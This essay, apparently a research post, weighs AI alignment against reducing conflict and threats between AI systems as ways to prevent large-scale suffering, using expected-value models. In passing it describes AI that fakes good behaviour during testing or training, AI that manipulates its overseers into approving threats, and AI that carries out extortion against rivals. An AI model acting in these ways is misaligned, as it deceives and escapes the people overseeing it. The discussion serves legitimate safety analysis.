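The organisations that work on s-risks also disagree about how central conflict is. The Center on Long-Term Risk has given it the most attention. Its 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, was mainly about how powerful AI systems could avoid destructive conflict.

When Clifton posted the preface to that agenda, a reader asked whether focusing on s-risks led to meaningfully different technical goals, since the section headings didn't suggest it did. The reader also worried that bringing in a particular ethical view could make cooperation harder, for instance with a developer who loved meat and wanted factory farming to spread to the stars. Clifton replied that the focus definitely changed which AI safety problems seemed most important and could make researchers more aware of dangers such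 as near misses. He added that he had tried to choose directions that people without this focus would also find valuable. The agenda is therefore imperfect evidence of what someone who cared only about suffering would work on.

The center has since broadened its concerns. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* described it as primarily concerned with AI systems deliberately creating suffering during conflicts with one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) also covers reasons an AI might create suffering outside conflict. The center's researchers study how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and a desire to punish emerge in language models, and how to steer models away from them.

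The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes two streams of research, an empirical one on these personas and a conceptual one on safe Pareto improvements. Conflict remains the main subject of the second stream, and the group says the 2020 agenda still influences its priorities. But the group, which has specialised more in AI conflict than any other, no longer treats it as the only important route to deliberate suffering. This change may partly reflect what researchers can test, since it is easier to run experiments on the personality of a single language model than on wars between superintelligent ones.

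The Center for Reducing Suffering puts more emphasis on values and institutions. Its paper *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* (2026) proposes a field that would study how laws, policies and norms for AI can reduce suffering. War and conflict are one area among several, along with public health, animal welfare, concentration of power, alignment and the welfare of AI systems. The center wants to choose between these areas by how important, solvable and neglected they are, and doesn't assume conflict will rank first.

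DiGiovanni supports this broader approach by arguing that an s-risk can occur only if the agents who hold most of the power aren't motivated enough to prevent it. Changing what people care about might therefore reduce every kind of s-risk, including ones that nobody has thought of. The argument works well for factory farming or suffering digital workers, but less well for executed threats. The most powerful agents might care a great deal about suffering and still fail to reach a deal with a weaker rival who is willing to cause it. Persuading more people to care could even give that rival more leverage.

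Changing values also has little lasting effect if humans lose control of the future to AI systems that don't share those values. The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts a similar point in its work on animals, where it says that governance can help but humanity will presumably also have to learn to control the goals of AI systems.

Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, also argue that the main problem is one of values. They divide the risks of large-scale suffering into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. They think the last is especially neglected, and one of their examples is an AI that expands factory farming because the society that built it approved of the practice. They treat conflict between AI systems as one of several reasons an AI might create digital suffering, rather than as its own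 category. They add that misaligned systems might also inflict suffering to deter others or make them comply.

A list of categories can't show that conflict is unimportant, and Leighton and Veldran may be writing for policymakers who find factory farming easier to picture than threats between superintelligent systems. But if the case for reducing conflict were as strong as its supporters hope, we might expect more people who share their concern about suffering to put it first.

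These groups agree more about some of the practical work than about the ranking. Warncke, Riché and Tan of the Center on Long-Term Risk argue in *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risk. Preventing them makes AI systems less likely to start wars out of spite or to be cruel when there is no war. Most people in the field would call this work alignment.

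## The case for ranking conflict below alignment

Someone can accept that AI conflict is a leading source of future suffering and still think alignment matters more. Upside-focused people can defend that ranking with four premises:

1. Misalignment is fairly likely, and it would lose nearly all the good the future could hold.
2. Catastrophic conflict between AI systems is less likely, and it would usually lose only part of that good.
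3. Wars between misaligned systems matter little, because neither side was going to create much good.
4. Aligned superintelligent systems would settle their disputes without our help.

If all four are true, conflict hardly matters where alignment fails and hardly happens where alignment succeeds.

80,000 Hours ranks the problems in roughly this order, and its site menu puts s-risks under "emerging priorities". In its profile *‘S-risks’*, it grants that this work could be "among the best ways of improving the long-term future". It recommends the work only sometimes, because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top problems. That reason concerns the available opportunities rather than how much is at stake. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that judgments of a problem's scale depend on values and worldview, and is "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in some ways.

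### How likely misalignment is and what it would cost

*The Problem*, an essay about superintelligent AI, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three most cited living AI scientists, as calling a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number". In April 2024 he put the existential threat at "more than 50%". Both figures cover more than misalignment, since AI could also destroy humanity through misuse or war. Other researchers who worry about misalignment have given figures of 5 or 10%. Estimates this far apart are closer to opinions than to measurements, but even 5% is a high probability for an event that could destroy nearly everything of value.

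Experiments on current models support the worry that AI systems might seek power, but they don't settle it. In 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* called the evidence "far from definitive". Some models turned hostile after training on insecure code, which shows that developers can't always predict what a model will learn.

If a company's internal tests catch a model doing things nobody authorised, that is evidence that training failed to give the model the restraint its developers wanted, but also that the company could find the failure before release. Such failures may be much harder to find in a superintelligent system, which could recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

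How far misbehaviour in today's models should raise someone's estimate of the risk from misalignment depends on how surprising it would be if alignment were going well. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that the first superintelligent systems will be dangerously misaligned. She thinks today's misbehaviour was 90% likely if they will be, and 60% likely if they won't, because new technology often goes wrong. Seeing it should raise her estimate to only about 27%. A much larger increase would require evidence she would rarely expect if alignment were going well, such as models that keep a hidden goal through training meant to remove it.

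The other half of the premise, that misalignment would lose nearly everything, depends less on the details. Many alignment researchers expect a misaligned superintelligence to fill space with things that have no experiences. Some allow about a one in ten chance that the result would be good on balance. If those good futures were half as good as an aligned one, misalignment would still lose 95% of the expected value.

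An aligned future could also be disappointing, as MacAskill expects. Alignment would then be less important, but executed threats would do just as much harm, so reducing conflict would become somewhat more important relative to alignment.

### Whether conflict is less likely

Even some people who prioritize s-risks think human extinction is more likely. The forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* ranks preventing s-risks from AI above alignment. Its rough estimates are that there is perhaps a 90% chance of several AI systems becoming powerful at around the same time, and that s-risks are 1–10% as likely as this. This implies a probability of about 1–9% for s-risks, though the post also gives a wider range of 0.1–10%.

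That author's ranking depends largely on how much moral weight extreme suffering gets. The author would accept one second of extreme suffering only in return for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 300 million to one, but calls this ratio highly unstable. Ana weighs good and bad equally, so she has no comparable weighting to offset a low probability. But she also has to count wars that destroy resources without causing mass suffering, and these could be more common than s-risks.

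An AI that doesn't care about humans may take their resources or kill them, but it usually has nothing to gain from making them suffer. Some alignment researchers therefore see few plausible paths to mass suffering and consider an indifferent AI the more likely failure. They agree that conflict and threats are the most plausible of those paths, and that someone who thinks s-risks matter far more than extinction should work on preventing them. But they put alignment first unless s-risks are given overwhelming weight.

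A catastrophic conflict also seems to require more things to go wrong than a misaligned takeover does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that several AI systems have comparable power, a 20% chance that they then fail to settle a major dispute, and a 20% chance that the resulting damage is permanent. The overall chance is 2%. But multiplying probabilities this way can make almost any outcome look unlikely, and a misaligned takeover also requires several steps. Developers have to build systems that plan and act in the world, give them the wrong goals, and fail to contain them.

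Work on conflict may not be able to prevent all of the 2%. A world that coordinates so badly that its AI systems go to war may have other fatal problems, such as a race to deploy unsafe systems. If half of these worlds would be lost even without the war, the figure for conflict falls to 1%. This discount should be smaller for alignment, which is partly a technical problem that even a well-coordinated world could fail to solve. It isn't zero, because developers racing each other may also skimp on alignment.

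Together, these arguments make it reasonable to think conflict is less likely than misalignment, but they don't show how much less likely. Nobody has estimated the two probabilities in a comparable way.

### Wars in which neither side is aligned

Suppose one AI wants to fill space with steel cubes and another with glass spheres. Ana sees no value in either, so she doesn't care whether they fight over the galaxy or whether one threatens to melt the other's cubes.

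This argument is weaker if one of the systems is only partly misaligned. An AI might care enough about humans to keep them alive but not enough to keep them happy, and a rival could gain something by threatening those humans. Powerful AI systems may descend from models trained on human writing, so mixed goals like this seem at least as plausible as an interest only in cubes. The systems might also use conscious minds to fight or work for them.

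Ana's reason to ignore these wars is strongest if she is pessimistic about alignment. If two powerful systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, both will be misaligned 81% of the time. That falls to 25% if each has a 50% chance, and to 1% if each has a 90% chance. An optimist about alignment has to take conflict more seriously, because more of the possible wars would damage something she values and she has less to gain from further alignment work.

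### Whether AI systems will solve bargaining themselves

War is wasteful, so a superintelligent AI has a strong incentive to learn how to avoid it, and it would probably understand bargaining much better than any human does. A human who works on bargaining theory to help such an AI is trying to outdo it at something it already has good reason to do well.

Supporters of conflict work sometimes strengthen this objection by accident. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* predicts that once people find ways to prevent destructive conflict, "every somewhat rational AI will voluntarily adopt them". It compares these methods to escrow, where a neutral party holds the goods so that people who distrust each other can trade. But if the methods are that attractive, AI systems have just as much reason to invent them on their own.

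Human work could still make a difference if some kinds of capable AI avoid conflict and others don't, because developers could try to build the peaceful kinds. Capable AIs could differ in this way if there are several good ways to reach an agreement and they are incompatible.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are competing for 100 units of energy. A would win a war 70% of the time, and each would lose 20 units by fighting, so war is worth 50 units to A and 10 to B. Peace saves the other 40. They could share this saving equally, which gives A 70 and B 30. Or they could divide all the energy in proportion to what war is worth to each, which gives A about 83 and B about 17. Either rule prevents the war if both systems use it. But if A insists on proportional shares and B on sharing the saving equally, they claim about 113 units between them, which is more than the 100 available.

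Applying either rule better doesn't help. If A and B can both change their minds, they can probably find a compromise, since any split that gives A between 50 and 90 units is better for both than war. The danger comes from systems that can no longer change their minds by the time they meet.

The first powerful systems may also be far from ideal bargainers. If they are successors to today's language models, they may follow bargaining habits from their training without considering the consequences. Groups of intelligent people have misjudged bluffs even after long deliberation, and an AI could make the same mistake against an equally clever opponent. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* also treats it as a serious possibility that bargaining problems persist between aligned superintelligent agents. If the leading developers all trained their systems to bargain in compatible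 ways, later systems might come to expect compatible bargaining from one another. Developers would have this opportunity only until they had trained the systems that go on to shape the future.

The ranking depends on how much risk remains after AI systems have done what they can to reduce it. Suppose conflict would otherwise have a 2% chance of ruining the future, and the systems would remove 90% of that risk themselves. That leaves only a 0.2% risk for humans to work on, so the fourth premise makes a large difference even if it is only partly correct.

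### Wars that aligned systems could still fight

An aligned AI's principals may want it to fight. Suppose a government orders AI system A to seize system B's mines, and would still accept the risk of war after careful reflection. If war follows, the government has endorsed it, and better alignment would only have made A more obedient. A conflict is unendorsed if it results from decisions that none of the systems' principals would endorse after careful reflection.

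The forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* uses endorsed conflict to argue that solving alignment would not drastically reduce the risk of catastrophe. Humans want incompatible things, so systems that serve different humans would work against one another. The systems would act far too quickly for human procedures to settle their disputes. According to the post, no AI could settle them either, because people served by other systems wouldn't accept its decisions.

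This seems too pessimistic. People with incompatible aims usually avoid fighting, and an aligned AI should slow down when its principals would want time to negotiate. People also accept rulings from judges they didn't choose, so they might accept rulings from an AI that all sides helped build. But none of this guarantees peace, especially if one side expects to win quickly.

Competition between companies raises a similar worry. A company may deploy an AI once it is reliable enough to give the company an advantage, even if it isn't reliable enough to keep the wider economy under human control. If every company does this, humans could gradually lose control even though each AI serves its owner. One answer is that the owners don't get what they want, because they eventually lose their profits and control too. This happens because they accept worse alignment in exchange for greater capabilities,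 so progress on alignment would give them a better option.

Some alignment researchers expect coordination between reasonably aligned systems to be much like coordination between humans. If they are right, the best way to prevent endorsed wars may be to improve diplomacy and other human institutions. Whether diplomats or programmers do this work doesn't affect its importance relative to alignment. A war that governments order their AI systems to fight is still AI conflict, and it could happen even if aligned systems are good at bargaining.

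Unendorsed wars are harder to explain, because an aligned AI could ask its overseers before it did anything irreversible. For such a war to start, the AI would have to bargain badly or misunderstand what its overseers want, and consulting them would have to fail to prevent the mistake. If each failure had an independent 10% chance, the chance of both would be 1%. In practice they would often occur together, because a crisis can leave the AI too little time to think or to consult anyone.

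Developers might build a rigid bargaining rule into an AI, or an early AI might bind itself to a demand before it understands the consequences. In either case, the AI may be unable to change course once it becomes wiser.

Of the three routes, this one is least weakened by the reply that a capable aligned AI would foresee the problem. Foresight helps only if the AI is already capable when someone makes the choice, and developers will make some choices before such an AI exists. An early system may also see the danger and still commit, because its rival might commit first. Conditional commitments would reduce this pressure, but somebody has to prepare them before the race begins.

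An AI that advises its overseers could gradually corrupt their preferences. For example, it might keep giving them persuasive arguments for standing firm against a rival until they approve a threat that would have horrified them a year earlier. Asking their permission would then not prevent the threat, because they would give it. Researchers who study unendorsed conflict therefore ask what the overseers would have accepted, on reflection, when they first deployed the AI.

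A capable AI that cared about its overseers' considered wishes would notice that it was manipulating them and show them the other side. An AI that only tried to satisfy their wishes of the moment might see nothing wrong. People may also ask for the corruption themselves, for instance if their group admires loyalty and they want help becoming more loyal. The reply therefore holds for accidental manipulation by a carefully aligned AI, but holds less well for manipulation that overseers welcome or that comes from a rival's AI. Better alignment would be much of the remedy for manipulation.

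A disaster might kill an AI's overseers or cut it off from them, leaving it to act on a mistaken idea of what they wanted that they can no longer correct. For example, the overseers may have told the AI to deter attacks, and it may conclude that it should retaliate after their deaths even though retaliation can no longer protect anyone.

Foresight helps a lot here, because a capable AI would expect to lose contact at some point and would ask in advance what to do. Its overseers could also tell it to choose restraint when in doubt. That leaves situations neither side thought to discuss, such as an unfamiliar kind of threat. Companies today mostly train AI to do tasks the way users like, so it learns little about how anyone would want it to respond to extortion. But a system able to fight a catastrophic war would probably recognise that gap, so this is the weakest of the three routes.

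Aligned AI assistants could also do much of the remaining research on conflict, probably far faster than people can today, so it makes sense to leave many questions to them and concentrate on choices that will come before they arrive. The fourth premise is therefore fairly convincing for unendorsed conflict between mature aligned systems, but much less convincing for the first years of powerful systems.

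### Making misaligned systems less prone to conflict

If alignment fails, developers may still be able to make the resulting AI less dangerous to its rivals by shaping how it bargains. A general tendency such as spite may be easier to influence than a precise goal.

At some point in training, a misaligned model may realise that it is being trained and start behaving well only to get through the process. Training can still change the model's goals before then, but afterwards rewards and penalties teach it how to look good and may have little effect on those goals.

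Selecting AI systems for outperforming their rivals can make them spiteful, but developers can stop doing this without knowing what goals the systems have learned. Suppose they train two systems to guard a vault and report what happens there. Both may fail to learn to value honest reports, and may instead care about some stand-in for human approval that nobody predicted. Rating each system on its own performance would still remove the pressure to want its rival to do badly.

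Human evolution gives some support to this idea. An observer who looked at how our ancestors competed and cooperated could have predicted that humans would sometimes want to help one another and sometimes want to do harm, even if the observer couldn't have predicted exactly what humans would come to care about.

Changing how AI systems are trained to prevent spite has limits. Spite learned in one setting may not extend to every future opponent, so there may be less to prevent. A model may also start to game its training so early that simple changes to that training no longer affect its motives. Developers can reward considerate behaviour and penalise hostile behaviour early on, even when training only one AI, but the case for a lasting effect is still mostly theoretical.

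Alignment therefore doesn't seem strictly necessary for reducing AI conflict. This is good news for Ben, who wants to prevent suffering whichever systems end up in control. It matters less to Ana if both systems are misaligned, since she has little to lose from a war between them. She gains more if only one is misaligned.

### An aligned system facing a misaligned one

The third and fourth premises both leave out the case where only one of the two AIs is aligned. Suppose A is aligned with humane values and B wants steel cubes. A would do a lot of good with its resources, so Ana cares whether they fight. B also wants to avoid a wasteful war, but it has no reason to care who else gets hurt.

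A may be well placed to protect itself. If anyone has aligned a powerful AI, people are probably fairly good at examining how such systems work internally, which would help A detect bluffs and prove its own intentions. A could also adopt a policy of refusing threats before it meets B. Its values might make it unwilling to give up a galaxy to prevent a comparatively small harm, or might even allow it to make threats itself.

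A would also benefit from knowing its own values. If A is sure that happiness can outweigh suffering, it can respond to a threat of torture by keeping the resources B demands and using them to create enough happiness to outweigh the torture. If A is unsure, B has more ways to threaten it. But unlike B, A has humans to protect and may need to stop and consult them while B acts. And even if A refuses a threat, B may still carry it out.

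For Ana, B's misalignment is still likely to be a bigger loss than the conflict. Suppose A and B would peacefully take 50 units of resources each. A would turn its share into 50 units of good, while B would make cubes. B's misalignment therefore loses 50 units of good even in peace, because an aligned B would have used its half well. If they instead fight an evenly matched war that destroys 30 units, A can expect to produce 35 units of good, 15 fewer than in peace. If B also used 10 units of its own resources to carry out threats, and these created 10 units of bad, the total loss from conflict would be 25 units for Ana.

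A worse war could reverse this. If it wiped out A's entire share, Ana would lose 50 units to conflict, as much as she loses to B's misalignment, and executed threats could add to that loss. But the war might not happen, and she loses 50 units to B's misalignment either way. If such a war had a 10% chance of happening, her expected loss from it would be 5 units. Aligning B would save the 50 units lost to misalignment and would probably make the war less likely too.

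## How the ranking changes with the weight on bad outcomes

A person choosing between working on AI alignment and working to reduce conflict between AI systems doesn't know which kind of future will occur, so she has to consider several. A model with four possible futures can show how her ranking of the two options depends on w, the weight she puts on bad outcomes. All the numbers are invented.

| Future | Probability | Good | Bad |
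|---|---|---|---|
| A: aligned and peaceful | 45% | 100 | 0 |
| B: aligned, with conflict | 5% | 90 | 5 |
| C: misaligned and peaceful | 45% | 0 | 0.1 |
| D: misaligned, with conflict | 5% | 0 | 1 |

A future's value is the good in it minus w times the bad, where w is the weight a person puts on bad outcomes. Future B is worth 85 to Ana, whose w is 1, and −160 to Ben, whose w is 50.

Future C contains little suffering because a misaligned AI may have no interest in it. The forum question *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* points out that if a single AI takes over and everyone who cares about suffering is gone, the AI has nobody left to threaten with suffering. Future D is worse because the systems fight. Future B contains the most suffering because an aligned AI can attract threats.

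Now compare two projects. The first removes all misalignment, so that C becomes A and D becomes B:

0.45 × (100 + 0.1w) + 0.05 × (90 − 4w) = 49.5 − 0.155w

The second removes all conflict, so that B becomes A and D becomes C:

0.05 × (10 + 5w) + 0.05 × 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.295w

| w | Removing all misalignment | Removing all conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 48.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 34 | 30 |
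| 1,000 | −105.5 | 295.5 |

The ranking reverses when w, the weight on bad outcomes, reaches about 109. Ana considers alignment about 60 times as important as conflict. Ben also puts alignment first, by about 42 to 15. He put conflict first in the opening example, with the same moral view, because there he expected conflict to create 2 units of bad on average. Here, removing conflict prevents only about 0.3 units.

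Above a w of about 319, removing misalignment makes the future worse. Turning C into A prevents a little suffering in 45% of futures, but turning D into B adds 4 units of bad in another 5%, and above that weight the added bad outweighs all the good that alignment brings. But if someone removed all conflict first, aligning the remaining systems would be worth 50 + 0.05w, which is positive at any weight. The person with a w of 1,000 would value it at 100.

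Aligning AI systems also makes it more valuable to reduce conflict between them. Once every system is aligned, removing conflict is worth 1 + 0.5w instead of 0.5 + 0.295w, because every remaining conflict damages a future that would have been good.

### Equal fractions and equal shifts

The table compares projects that each remove an entire risk, but the ranking would be the same if each project removed a hundredth of its risk. Another way to compare the projects is by how much good each does when it shifts the same amount of probability.

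Shifting a unit of probability from misaligned futures to aligned ones gains 99 − 0.31w, and shifting it from B to A gains 10 + 5w. For Ana, one percentage point of the first shift is worth about 0.99 and one of the second about 0.15. For Ben, the figures are about 0.84 and 2.6, so he now ranks reducing conflict first. The ranking flips when w is about 17 instead of 109.

Most of the difference comes from how common the two problems are. Half of futures are misaligned, while only 5% are in B. Removing 1% of each problem therefore moves 0.5 percentage points of probability from misaligned to aligned futures, but only 0.05 points from B to A. Comparing equal shifts in probability leaves out this tenfold difference.

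The rest comes from future D. Removing all conflict turns D into C as well as B into A, and turning D into C does much less good. The equal shift includes only the change from B to A. If conflict work moved as much probability from D to C as from B to A, the threshold for equal shifts would be about 29.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) has the same problem when it compares humanity's chance of survival with how well the future goes if humanity survives. It supposes that the chance of survival is 80% and that a surviving civilization can expect to achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Raising the second figure by one percentage point then does 8 times as much good as raising the first by one point. The ratio rises to 36 if each figure is instead raised by a hundredth of its distance from 100%, because that distance is 90 points for the second figure and 20 for the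 first.

Forethought prefers to compare equal fractions, which is also the better choice here given the assumption that alignment and conflict are equally difficult and equally well funded. Shifting one percentage point out of B removes a fifth of the conflict between aligned systems and their rivals, while shifting one point from misaligned to aligned futures removes only a fiftieth of misalignment. Treating these two shifts as equally hard would mean assuming that conflict is much easier to reduce than misalignment.

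Equal shifts are more useful when someone already has estimates for particular projects. If Ben thinks that a treaty would move one point from B to A and that a research programme would align one point of misaligned futures, he should support the treaty.

### How a forecast can do the work of a moral weight

Suppose conflict in B creates 50 units of bad instead of 5, and nothing else changes. The threshold for removing each whole risk falls from about 109 to about 10, and the threshold for equal shifts falls from about 17 to 1.6. Ben, whose moral view hasn't changed, would now put conflict first by either measure.

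| Bad in future B | Threshold for removing each whole risk | Threshold for equal shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 247 |
| 1 | 980 | 98 |
| 5 | 109 | 17 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.6 |

A pessimistic forecast can lower the value of B as much as a high moral weight can, because the weight is multiplied by the amount of bad expected. A person with a w of 10 who expects 50 units of bad subtracts 500 from the value of B, and so does a person with a w of 100 who expects 5. An observer who knew only that both worry about B couldn't tell which is suffering-focused and which is pessimistic about conflict.

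Under some forecasts, removing the whole risk of conflict ranks below removing the whole risk of misalignment, however much weight bad outcomes get. If B contains only 0.5 units of bad, for example, removing misalignment prevents exactly as much suffering as removing conflict and creates far more good.

The original figure of 5 units of bad is already pessimistic. If a unit of resources makes as much bad as good, 5% of all resources would have to go to carrying out threats, and even 1% looked high when we considered why anyone would carry out a threat. At 1%, B contains 1 unit of bad and the threshold is 980. B would contain 50 units if, for example, 5% of resources went to carrying out threats and each unit of those resources made 10 times as much bad as it could have made good.

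The probabilities of misalignment and conflict matter as much as severity. If the chance of misalignment is 10% instead of 50%, and a tenth of both aligned and misaligned futures still involve conflict, the threshold falls from 109 to about 18. An optimist about alignment therefore needs a much lower weight to put conflict first. If misalignment stays at 50% but AI systems settle nine out of ten disputes themselves, only 1% of futures involve conflict. Again, no weight puts conflict first, because peaceful misaligned systems now cause enough suffering that alignment work prevents as much suffering as conflict work does.

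In an *AMA* (an online question-and-answer session) with Tobias Baumann, one participant thought that disagreement about s-risks came mostly from moral views rather than from different estimates of how likely or severe s-risks are. The reply was that moral and factual disagreements both play a significant role.

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (Althaus 2018) proposes a way to separate a person's values from her expectations about the future. Her N-ratio is the weight she gives to bads compared with goods, which is w in the model. Her E-ratio is the amount of good she expects in the future for every unit of bad. The more her E-ratio exceeds her N-ratio, the more she should favour preventing extinction, and the more her N-ratio exceeds her E-ratio, the more she should favour preventing s-risks or otherwise improving the quality of the future.

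In the four-future model, the expected good is 49.5 and the expected bad is 0.345, so the E-ratio is about 143. Someone with a w of 120 is below that ratio, so she still expects the future to be worth having, but she ranks reducing conflict above alignment.

To estimate people's N-ratios, Althaus suggests asking them to imagine a new world in which X people live in a utopia and 100 people suffer extremely, and to give the smallest X for which they would create it. If each person in the utopia counts as one unit of good and each person in extreme suffering as one unit of bad, an answer of 10,000 implies a w of 100. On the model's original numbers, a person would need to answer about 10,900 or more to rank reducing conflict first. Many people would struggle to say whether their answer is above or below that, and Althaus warns that it could change with the wording or from one week to the next.

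### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that conflict is equally likely whether alignment succeeds or fails, but an unaligned AI may be more willing to start conflicts, as DiGiovanni suggests. Suppose conflict happens in 18% of misaligned futures and 2% of aligned ones, which keeps the overall chance at 10%. Suppose also that newly aligned systems fight as rarely as other aligned ones. Alignment work then prevents many conflicts as a side effect, so the threshold rises from 109 to about 1,000 and alignment never becomes harmful. If aligned systems instead attract threats and the two percentages are reversed, the threshold falls to about 57.

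The futures that alignment work saves may also be worse than the average aligned future. Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of an existential catastrophe and achieves 19% of the best feasible value if it avoids one. The badly run world has a 38% risk and achieves 1% if it avoids one. Someone who learns that her work prevented a catastrophe is 95% likely to be in the badly run world. She should therefore expect to have saved a future worth 1.9% of the best feasible value, rather than the 10% she would have expected before.

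The same could be true of a civilization that barely managed to align its AI. If the futures saved from misalignment contained half as much good as other aligned futures, the threshold would fall from 109 to about 54. But anyone who discounted alignment work for this reason would also have to discount conflict work, since a world that barely avoids a war may also be badly run.

**Different weights for different kinds of suffering.** One person in Althaus's discussion would need many years of flourishing to accept a minute of torture, but only an hour of it to accept a week of depression, so no single w describes her views. Suppose she gives a weight of 100 to suffering in conflicts and a weight of 1 to the milder suffering in future C. Removing all conflict is then worth about 30.5 to her and removing all misalignment about 29.5, so she narrowly puts conflict first. With a weight of 100 on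 all suffering, she would put alignment first.

Some people think that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering, so no finite w represents their view. If all the suffering in the model is of that kind, they compare the projects by expected suffering and use happiness only to break ties. Removing misalignment adds 0.155 units of expected bad, and removing conflict prevents 0.295, so they put conflict first and consider removing misalignment harmful. But this ranking depends on the forecast for B. If B contains 0.5 units of bad, both projects prevent 0.07 units of expected bad, and the tie-breaker favours alignment.

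The formula assumes that value adds up, so the 100th unit of good is worth as much as the first. This is false on views that limit how much value good things can add. On other views, value depends on averages or equality, and the formula may work better for these than it seems to. Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many such views behave like additive ones when a large enough population is unaffected by our choices.

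Suppose someone wants to raise the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, and the very large population she can't affect has an average of 2. A new life at 5 is 3 above the average, and a new life at −5 is 7 below it. She therefore acts roughly as if she were adding up well-being and giving the bad life 7/3 times as much weight as the good one. If that population had an average of −2, perhaps because it included many suffering wild animals, the good life would count for more than the bad one.

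**Uncertainty about the inputs.** Nobody knows the true value of any number in the first table, and a single best guess can be a poor substitute for the full range of possibilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that conflict in B would create 0.5 units of bad and a 10% chance that it would create 50. The value of each project depends on the average, 5.45 units, which gives a threshold of about 99. Almost all of that average, and so almost all of her reason to work on conflict, comes from the possibility she thinks is unlikely. If she used only the more likely figure, no moral weight would lead her to put conflict first.

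## Whether the case holds without a suffering-focused view

Almost anyone who cares about the far future can accept that reducing AI conflict is worth some effort, even if they give suffering no extra weight. Conflict would make that future worse, and the first few people to study a problem can usually make progress more easily than the thousandth. To rank reducing conflict above alignment when the two are equally difficult and equally well funded, a person who gives suffering no extra weight would have to expect conflict to destroy more value than misalignment.

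### What a classical utilitarian has to believe

Suppose Ana, who weighs good and bad equally, thinks there is a 10% chance that misalignment destroys all the value of the future. For conflict to matter as much to her, it has to be very destructive, fairly likely, or both. A 20% chance of a war that permanently destroys half the value of the future would be enough, as would a 50% chance that executed threats use 10% of all resources. If bad things take far fewer resources to make than good ones, a milder forecast would be enough.

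One reason to doubt forecasts like these is that hardly any agent wants suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz build an optimistic argument on this in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They write that future agents might share the values we would hold after ideal reflection, hold the opposite values, or care about things we would be indifferent to. The range of possible preferences is vast, so values that drift away from ours will probably end up unrelated to ours rather than opposed, as with an AI that wants steel cubes.

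Brauner and Grosse-Holz next consider minds created specifically to be happy or miserable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Only a fraction of that goes into conscious experience, and only a fraction of that into the most intense moments. Minds designed only for experience might be many times more efficient, so they could matter far more than any suffering that arises as a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect many more agents to want happy minds than miserable ones. They estimate that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite aims, though they call the figures in this estimate wild guesses. They conclude that settling space would be good in expectation on most views that value welfare, but not on an overwhelming majority of them.

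Executed threats don't fit this pattern, because a threatener can create suffering without wanting it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge in a note that a mix of altruistic and indifferent agents encourages blackmail, but they expect blackmail to use few resources because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone.

Even with a ratio as favourable as 40 to 1, conflict might not be negligible. If one unit of resources goes into deliberate cruelty and another into executed threats for every 40 that go into good things, the future is worth 38 to Ana when good and bad are weighted equally. A 10% chance of losing that future to misalignment is an expected loss of 3.8, while executed threats in the other 90% of cases are an expected loss of 0.9. Alignment is then about four times as important as preventing those threats, compared with about 60 times in the four-future model.

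Critics of the optimistic argument consider 40 to 1 much too high and would accept 10 to 1 at most. The agents most likely to spread through space are those driven to exist and multiply, and they may create suffering while believing they are doing good, for example by filling other planets with wildlife. Someone in 1921 who was similarly optimistic that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. If a good future requires getting many things right while suffering is simple to produce, most futures that fall short will contain plenty of suffering and little of real value.

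In the example above, replacing 40 with 10 lowers the value of the future to 8. Misalignment then loses 0.8 and threats still create 0.9, so reducing conflict is slightly more important than alignment, even for Ana. But this assumes that executed threats take about 8% of all the resources that anyone puts to good or bad use, when even 1% looked high. If threats take a tenth as much, alignment is again about ten times as important as reducing conflict. The critics' point also supports reducing conflict only indirectly, mainly by making alignment look less important, because wildlife suffering on distant planets makes an aligned future less valuable whether or not AI systems ever fight.

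The two sides also disagree about cooperation, which bears more directly on conflict. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to develop good tools for coordination, since compromise usually benefits everyone. They add that a civilization that avoids extinction until it settles space has probably learned to coordinate well. Critics answer that rational agents can pass up enormous gains from trade, for reasons such as private information and clashing commitments. The optimists therefore expect few executed threats partly because they assume future agents will cooperate, which is what the critics dispute. Their point about surviving civilizations is better evidence, but it applies to civilizations that solved their problems over a long time. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that gain power within a few years and settle space before anyone has tested how well they cooperate.

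A classical utilitarian can reasonably conclude from this that reducing conflict between AI systems deserves some effort. To make it her top priority, she has to expect a lot of conflict or think that suffering takes far fewer resources to create than happiness.

### When there is a limit to how good the future can be

Ana assumes that value adds up without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider other assumptions in their Forethought essay on bargaining between groups with different values. They ask which moral views can expect a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could, after those groups have traded with and threatened one another. They suppose that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of all resources.

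| How the view counts value | Prospects for a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| Upper limit on total value after subtracting bads from goods; bads not very heavy | Likely |
| The same limit, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Upper limit on goods, with bads counted separately down to a lower limit at least as large | Unlikely, and the future is worth zero at most |
| Upper limit on goods, with bads counted separately and no lower limit, or a far larger one | Unlikely, and the future is probably worse than nothing |
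| No upper limit; bads not very heavy | Uncertain |
| No upper limit; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |

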